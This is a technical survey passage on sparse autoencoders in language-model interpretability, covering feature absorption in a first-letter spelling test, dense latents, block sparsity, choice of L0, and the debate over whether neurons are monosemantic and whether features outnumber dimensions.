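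- A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable.
- Searching for better codes with the same dictionary reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause.

The differences in the second check are small. Both parts of the error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part can't be dismissed as harmless noise.

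Tiling would produce error of this kind. On the circle with eight latents, the error changes direction every time the nearest latent changes, and the best linear map explains only 5% of it. But tiling error should shrink as the tiles get finer, so tiled manifolds may contribute to the observed error but don't explain why it stays constant.

The same study also found evidence for the sparse-sum model. The squared length of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, as it would be if the activation were a sum of many one-dimensional features. But this test can't distinguish a sum of a few features from a sum of many, so it is better evidence that features add together than that only a few are active at once.

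### Latents that fire all the time

Some latents in trained autoencoders are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) traced these dense latents in Gemma 2 2B to the model's activations. They removed from the activations all the directions spanned by the dense latents and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense ones appeared as before. Researchers had previously suspected that dense latents were a fault of training, and some had added penalties to remove them.

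Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A variable that is always present and can be positive or negative would be expected to produce such a pair, since each latent can represent only one sign. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows mathematically that splitting such a variable between two latents is optimal in a simple case. It also explains why no dense latent fires on more than half of all tokens, and why the pairs disappear if latents are allowed to be negative.

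Sun and colleagues identified several things that dense latents do:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some in early layers distinguish words with content, such as nouns and verbs, from words like "the" and "in".
- In the last layer analysed, 21 dense latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some affect how confident the model is. Removing one pair's direction made the model's predictions noticeably less spread out.
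- One pair reconstructs most of the direction in which the activations vary most, with no clear meaning.

Another group of latents in the middle layers follows the current topic. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing the activation towards one latent of a pair made the model write about the matching topic. A language model judging the results could usually tell which latent had been used if it saw examples from the same text, but with examples from other texts it couldn't tell in 53 to 80% of cases for the strongest pairs. These latents affect the output, but they may not have the fixed meaning that the interpretability condition requires.

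Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be mixtures of sparse features, and even where the model has dense variables, the latents may be combinations of those variables. Still, there is good evidence that part of each activation is not sparse, though that part seems to involve only a small share of the latents.

### Sparsity in groups of directions

The circles are easier to reconcile with sparsity than the dense latents are. Most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays, and on those the whole weekday plane can be inactive. Engels and colleagues, in their paper on the circles, therefore proposed replacing each direction in the sum with a small group of directions:

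$$x = V_1 a_1 + V_2 a_2 + \dots + V_M a_M + \text{error}$$

Here $V_i$ is a matrix whose columns span the space of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is now a short list of numbers. On any one token, most of these lists are all zeros, but when a feature is present, all its numbers may be nonzero.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) turns this idea into an autoencoder called the block-sparse featurizer. It divides the latents into small blocks and counts active blocks instead of active latents. In the TopK version, the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks whose vectors of values are longest. With a block for the weekday plane, Tuesday's code is $(0.62, 0.78)$ and counts as one active block, so tiling no longer makes the code sparser. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar design and adds a penalty for using more dimensions in a block than necessary.

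In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested blocks on artificial activations made from 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes, with four present at a time. On average, the best-matching block explained 77% of the variance in a feature's contribution, compared with 36% for the best single latent of an ordinary autoencoder. Grouping the ordinary latents after training raised their score to as much as 65%, though less when features tended to occur together. The blocks had favourable settings, with the right number active and enough dimensions for every shape, but still often split a curved feature between two blocks. On real vision models, most features were split among several blocks.

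Allowing groups also makes the sparsity claim easier to satisfy. If a single block spanned the whole activation space, every activation would have exactly one active block, so the claim is informative only if the blocks are small. According to *Inside BSF* from bdtechtalks, the concepts that the original block-sparse featurizers recovered typically had two to four dimensions. Token position isn't sparse even with small blocks, because a block that represents it would have to be active on every token.

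One can distinguish a true group from a bundle of single features by looking at the values inside a block when it is active. If weekdays are seven separate features, the values should form seven clusters with none in between, and the model should respond to intermediate values only as mixtures of two days. If the plane is one feature, intermediate values should occur in ordinary text and have their own meaning, such as late on Tuesday. The intermediate points in Mistral favour a single feature, but they come from phrases written for the purpose, and nobody intervened on them.

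One could test whether activations as a whole are sparse sums by training block and ordinary autoencoders with the same number of nonzero values per token, then measuring the unpredictable error as their width increases. If the error persists in ordinary autoencoders because they force groups into single directions, it should fall as the block autoencoders get wider. If it stays constant in the block autoencoders too, some of the activation is probably not a sparse sum of either kind.

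## The first-letter experiment and the errors that sparsity pressure causes

Even when an activation is a sparse sum of single directions, the sparsest code may not be the one the language model uses. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as being the word "short", never occurs without a general one, such as starting with S. An autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by leaving the general feature out of the code whenever the specific one is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this error feature absorption and found it in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

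### The spelling task

Spelling suits such a test because anyone can check a word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. If the probe is accurate on those, a single direction is enough to read the letter from the activation.

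They then looked for the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to each probe. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. One or two latents usually stood out for each letter, so the autoencoders seemed to contain first-letter latents. But none of the autoencoders matched the probes' F1. In the sparsest ones, the latents had high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In the least sparse ones, the latents had high recall and low precision.

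### The latent that misses "short"

Latent 6510 in one layer-3 dictionary detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and Gemma can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires instead.

The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model's score for S fell sharply relative to the other letters. No other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Gemma therefore uses the S direction to spell "short", but in the dictionary that direction is part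 of the latent for the word.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Suppose that "short" makes up 20% of S words. The activation is $p + c$ for "short" and $p$ for every other S word. Two dictionaries reconstruct these activations exactly:

| Decoder vectors | Code for other S words | Code for "short" | Average L1 cost |
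|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ |
| $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, \sqrt{2})$ | $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1.41 = 1.08$ |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, but its general latent doesn't activate on "short". A one-step encoder can easily produce this error. If the general latent's encoder vector is $p - c$, its reading is 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. Its decoder vector still points along $p$, so checking only the decoder wouldn't reveal the error.

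Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the second decoder vector points along $c + \delta p$, the L1 penalty for "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues proved a similar result for decoder vectors of unrestricted length. In that case, the average penalty in this example would fall to 1.0.

In a real model, the direction for the word itself is probably much stronger than the one for its first letter. The blended vector then points mostly along $c$, which fits the low similarity of 0.12. The reduction in the sparsity penalty on each occurrence also gets closer to 1, the full penalty for the general latent.

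Absorption can happen without a spare latent, unlike the "red triangle" merger described earlier. But it depends on "short" never occurring without S, because the second dictionary can't reconstruct $c$ alone without a negative latent value. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, it learned the absorbed solution. When the specific feature appeared with the general one in 95% of its occurrences, absorption was partial, and the general latent's value fell from 1 to 0.67 whenever both features were present.

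A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty, also absorbed a feature in a test with $k = 2$. But the artificial activations contained 2.14 features on average, so $k$ was slightly too small for the true code. With a large enough $k$, both dictionaries could reconstruct everything and would have the same loss.

Sparsity can also favour keeping only the general latent. Suppose that $n$ related features are present at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus a perpendicular part of its own with length $\alpha$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $n\lambda$. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $n\alpha^2$, which is cheaper when

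$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 n}{n - 1}$$

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived this boundary in *HiPACE*, and it predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings they tried. They call this absorption too, although here the specific latents disappear and the general one survives.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in Gemma, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure:

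1. Find the main latents for a letter with a sparse probe, a classifier that may use only a few latents. If adding another latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count it as a main latent too. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would affect the model's answer.
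4. Count a case of absorption if one latent has a clearly larger effect than any other and its decoder vector has some similarity to the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. Changing the width or L0 reduced absorption but never removed it. The effect of width makes sense, because a wider dictionary has more latents for specific words, and these can fire in place of the general one. However, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that autoencoders can recover features at every level of a hierarchy.

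The procedure probably undercounts absorption because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, avoids the second problem by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the original rates. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), autoencoders for four layers of Gemma-2-2B had average absorption scores between 24% and 36%, with a wide spread around each average.

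### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Using a narrower dictionary reduces feature absorption but worsens feature hedging, in which latents mix in parts of features that have no latent of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced hedging to correlations between features.

In the example with $p$ and $c$, suppose there is only one latent. If it points along $p$, it reconstructs most S words perfectly but leaves an error of 1 on "short", so the average error is 0.20. Turning it about 13 degrees towards $c$ adds a small error on the other words but reduces the error on "short" by more, and the average falls to 0.153. The best single direction therefore contains about a quarter as much $c$ as $p$. Chanin and colleagues found the same proportion when they trained a one-latent autoencoder on features with these frequencies.

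The reconstruction term causes hedging, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily help. In this example, adding some $c$ to the latent doesn't make it fire more often. When two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one instead picks up a negative amount of the other, even though the model may give no meaning to the opposite of that feature.

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now cover. The researchers measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the movement was greatest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was much smaller in wider dictionaries but still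 above zero at 65,536 latents.

In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. This is consistent with hedging, although an old latent might also change when a general latent splits into more specific ones.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix features if too few may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial activations with five perpendicular features, of which two were present on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. The autoencoder learned all five correctly with L0 set to 2. When L0 was set to 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even though training started there, and the latents for the other four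 features each took on part of the feature they tended to occur with.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with 50 features and a true average of 11 per activation. Every latent was a mixture at an L0 of 5, while many were still correct at an L0 of 18. When limited to an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed one that training found. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. They also proved that when L0 is too low, small changes towards mixed latents reduce the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary wherever it starts.

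Starting training with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. When L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder still learned the correct features, but when it was raised from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a way to find a suitable L0 for a real model without knowing its features. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder vectors should be more similar. The researcher trains autoencoders at several L0 values and computes the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes on over 100 classification tasks also did best at an L0 of about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

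The method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding an exact value. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. A real model may also give related features similar directions, so the dictionary with the least overlap isn't necessarily the right one. There may not be one best L0 for all latents. In the spelling experiment, first-letter latents had the best F1 at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and the best value also varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents in Gemma and too low for others.

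### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka autoencoders use nested dictionaries, which are meant to prevent absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that still fired on "Lily".

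On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40 and 65,536 latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the effects would partly cancel. On artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than ordinary or standard Matryoshka training on several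 tests, and absorption stayed low. They don't expect one weight to be right for every latent.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises decoder vectors that point in similar directions. In the worked example, $c$ is perpendicular to $p$, while the blend has a similarity of 0.71 with $p$, so the true pair incurs a smaller penalty. Comparing all pairs of latents would take too long, so each step divides them into random groups and penalises each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the group. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 70, the method cut absorption by 65% and the merging of independent features by 15%. It explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK but about 2% more than Matryoshka, and it added little to the training time.

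The penalty rests on the assumption that the model's features are close to perpendicular. If neighbouring weekdays have similar directions, it could push their latents apart and make them less accurate. *C²R* (2026) aims to make the penalty more selective by also accounting for the latents' activity, and reports further improvement when combined with OrtSAE.

Some of the evidence for these remedies is weak. Matryoshka and OrtSAE both did better on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing a few latents can erase an unwanted concept from a classifier. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that this score and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, can get worse as an autoencoder trains, and advises against using either. That may explain why the best weights for Matryoshka differed between the two scores. The paper didn't cover the absorption measure,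 so the large reductions in absorption are better evidence, at least for first letters.

### Whether an absorbed latent is an error

The absorbed code is arguably a reasonable description. It loses no information, because the latent for "short" includes the S direction and the word itself implies its first letter. Leaving out what is already implied makes the description shorter, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

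But whether the code is correct depends on which variables the model itself uses. In the spelling experiment, removing the S direction from the latent for "short" removed that latent's effect on the answer, and the probe had found this same direction across S words in general. So the model was using the general feature on "short", and the code should have included it. The evidence for "Lily" is weaker because it comes from comparing dictionaries, not from intervening on the model. If a model had no general variable for a group of words, a latent with exceptions could be the correct description.

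The gap matters either way to someone who uses a latent as a detector. In the worked example, the S latent is never wrong when it fires, but it misses 20% of S words. Looking at the passages where it fires most strongly wouldn't reveal this, because they would all contain S words. The misses are concentrated in cases common enough to have their own latents, which may be the ones the user most needs to catch. Chanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about latents that are supposed to detect bias or deception.

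The user could add the absorbing latents to the detector, but would first have to find them all. Finding them, like measuring how many cases the original latent misses, requires examples of the concept collected without using that latent.

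## Readable neurons and the case for more features than dimensions

Most of the dictionaries described so far are several times wider than the activations they reconstruct. That width makes sense if models store more features than they have dimensions, a belief that rests mainly on a geometric argument and a toy model. In autumn 2026, researchers at the AI company Goodfire reported that most neurons in current language models each have one main function, and argued that the field had misread its early evidence that features outnumber dimensions. Their results weaken the case that features outnumber neurons, but have much less bearing on the residual stream, where many recent autoencoders are trained.

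### Room for extra directions

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are polysemantic neurons*, gives the number as roughly $e^{Cd}$, where $C$ depends on how much overlap one allows.

To see where this comes from, suppose that no two directions may have a cosine similarity above $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$. Each direction then rules out two caps on the sphere of possible directions, one around itself and one around its opposite. Together the caps cover at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the surface, so there is always room for another direction until one has placed at least

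$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the formula guarantees about 50,000 directions at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about $5 \times 10^{19}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. In 100 dimensions, it guarantees only four directions at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which is less than the 100 perpendicular directions that already fit.

Using the directions is harder than fitting them in. If $k$ features of strength 1 are present and their directions are random, the dot product with an absent feature's direction is typically off by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In Gemma, this error is 0.09 with 20 features present, which a threshold can easily remove, but 0.66 with 1,000. The extra directions therefore help only a model whose features are sparse.

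### A small network that uses the room

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would ever lead a network to take advantage of this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained small networks to pass $n$ features through a layer with only $m$ dimensions and recover them on the other side:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

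The smallest case, two equally important features and one dimension, can be solved by hand. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present. The network has two obvious options:

- It can store feature 1 and always guess the average for feature 2. The expected loss is the variance of feature 2, which is $p/3 - p^2/4$.
- It can store the features in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only feature 1 is present, the first output is correct and the ReLU sets the second to zero. The features interfere only when both are present, and the expected loss is $p^2/3$.

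The first option has the lower loss when both features are always present (0.08 against 0.33), but the second has the lower loss when each is present 10% of the time (0.003 against 0.031). The second is better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. It needs the ReLU, because without it feature 1 alone would produce a spurious negative value for feature 2.

Trained networks behaved in much the same way. With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. As the features became sparser, it first stored some of them in opposite pairs and later arranged all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues saw the same progression with 20 features in five dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions. Versions without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

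These networks show that superposition can happen, but not that it happens in a language model, because the researchers supplied sparse features, more features than the layer had dimensions, and a loss that rewards recovering every feature. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### A second look at the cars and dogs

The main evidence from a real network was the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car detector feeds into neurons that mostly detect dogs. Nick Cammarata found it with Chris Olah in 2019. Cammarata withdrew their interpretation in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

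If the network were storing "car" as a pattern across dog neurons, some later neuron would have to detect that pattern while ignoring the same neurons when they respond to dogs. Cammarata says "nothing reads that combination". He also says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

He also has a new explanation for the neuron that fires on both cars and cats. He thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. *Zoom In* had found no common element in the images that excite the neuron most. The new explanation is easy to test, because if it is right, the neuron should also fire on V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car.

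Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret late layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture. He retrained the network with later improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a better test of the superposition hypothesis, which predicts that a smaller network will put more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, the neurons in smaller networks had broader meanings. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one had neurons for many specific kinds of car. In the toy model's terms, the small networks were dropping fine distinctions rather than overlapping them.

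The essay is explicitly an informal working hypothesis, and legibility is partly a matter of judgement. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also provides some contrary evidence from the original network. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings, so at least some combinations of neurons there were more readable than the neurons themselves. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

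### Neurons in current language models

A neuron in most current language models multiplies two readings of the input, so it can take large negative values as well as large positive ones. Cammarata calls the two signs its poles and interprets each separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

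He attributes some of the difference to better tools. One neuron that fires on the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. He thinks much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons that start with one meaning and extend to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would probably call it polysemantic.

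As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. Treating the poles separately also complicates the link to superposition. If a neuron's two poles have unrelated jobs, the layer stores two features in one dimension, as in the toy model's opposite pairs. A layer could therefore have up to twice as many features as neurons even if every pole had a single clear meaning.

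### Testing the descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

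They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as secondary, so they can count a neuron as interpretable even if it fires on several subjects. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

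AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token and put them into the model in place of the real ones | The most damage that could be repaired after removing the neuron | 73% repaired |
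| Write text that activates the neuron | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text | Stronger than any observed |

Random text is an easy comparison because few random passages resemble the ones that activate a given neuron. A description that is much too broad can therefore still score well, as Gao and colleagues pointed out about scores for latents. The simulation result is more convincing because it measures whether the description captures the neuron activity that the model depends on, but it covers only strong activations. Writing text that strongly activates a neuron shows that the description contains a sufficient cause, but the neuron could have others.

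Other groups had already found neurons more useful than commonly thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely using MLP neurons as using autoencoder latents. If so, one of the main reasons to prefer latents in MLP layers no longer holds.

### Replies to Goodfire

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, gave the most detailed support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both in questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same each time.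 In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One would expect this to be much more common if neurons routinely combined unrelated features, since firing for one feature would also write the other.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) questioned the sparsity result. Goodfire's test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but left untouched another expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

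inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, an explanation of one token's processing would be very long.

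They also worry that the router may make expert neurons look cleaner than they are, because an expert that receives only similar tokens will have neurons that fire on similar tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. They haven't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

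In a shorter reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these, and unusual inputs are where people most want to predict a model's behaviour.

*Media Monitor* reports that several established researchers were unconvinced by the larger claims. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far.

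### Mixed neurons without crowding

Even if Goodfire is wrong and many neurons are polysemantic, the model may not have more features than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that some neurons represented several features even in small networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the random starting weights can place two features closest to the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activations can then keep them there.

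In a simplified calculation where 1,000 features each settle on one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron, even though nine-tenths of the neurons would have no feature. With 1,000 neurons, about a quarter would have two or more features.

Features can also be spread over several neurons when there are no more features than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for the image classifier AlexNet, the principal components of the activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the neurons. There are never more principal components than neurons, so this improvement came from rotating the axes and did not require an overcomplete dictionary.

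Some apparent polysemanticity comes from the way people look for it. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may just detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound in the usual measures of superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in GPT-2, the neurons most active on positive film reviews overlap by more than 60% with those most active on negative ones, and takes this as a sign of polysemanticity. But the two kinds of review share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a neuron with only one meaning, such as "film", would also be in the overlap.

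A neuron may even have a single meaning that the researcher doesn't recognise. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of somebody who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. To that person, the inputs that activate it would look unrelated.

### Why the residual stream is different

Goodfire's evidence concerns neurons, and one can ask whether a neuron is readable only because the network treats it as a unit. In the residual stream there is nothing equivalent. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the stream $h$ by a matrix $A$. If one replaces $h$ with $Mh$, for any invertible matrix $M$, and $A$ with $AM^{-1}$, the result is unchanged:

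$$(AM^{-1})(Mh) = Ah$$

Training therefore has little reason to give any one coordinate a meaning. Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis.

The nonlinear function prevents such a swap for neurons. ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. This is why we can reasonably hope that individual neurons have meanings, and why readable neurons don't imply readable coordinates in the stream.

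The layer inside the toy model has no such function either, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a similar distinction about real models. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model close to its full capacity, but not in its neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. She thinks the drawbacks of error correction would probably outweigh its benefits. She also points out that VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's parameters into components, found fewer active MLP components than neurons.

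### Counting the directions that neurons write

Readable neurons might even be evidence for overcompleteness in the stream. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe, each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The models' published configurations show how many such vectors there are:

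| Model | Residual stream dimensions | Neurons per layer | Layers | Neurons in total | Neurons per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 9,216 | 26 | 239,616 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 32 | 458,752 | 112 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 25,600 | 64 | 1,638,400 | 320 |

A single layer of Qwen3-32B writes 25,600 vectors into the residual stream, where at most 5,120 can be linearly independent. If each neuron had its own meaning and its vector were a feature of the stream, that layer alone would give the stream five times as many features as dimensions. Cammarata's result would then be evidence against overcompleteness in the MLP but for it in the stream.

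The second "if" is doubtful, because neurons with different meanings can write mixtures of the same few variables. Suppose the stream stores "plural" along one axis and "animal" along another. A neuron for "rocks" writes $(1, 0)$, one for "dog" writes $(0, 1)$ and one for "dogs" writes $(1, 1)$. All three neurons are readable and their vectors point in different directions, but the stream has only two features. The "John" neuron shows the reverse mismatch, since its one vector serves two unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers may write many of the same directions.

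The model's vocabulary presents the same difficulty. Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens, each with its own vector in 2,304 dimensions, but these vectors could be combinations of a smaller number of properties, such as language, part of speech and subject.

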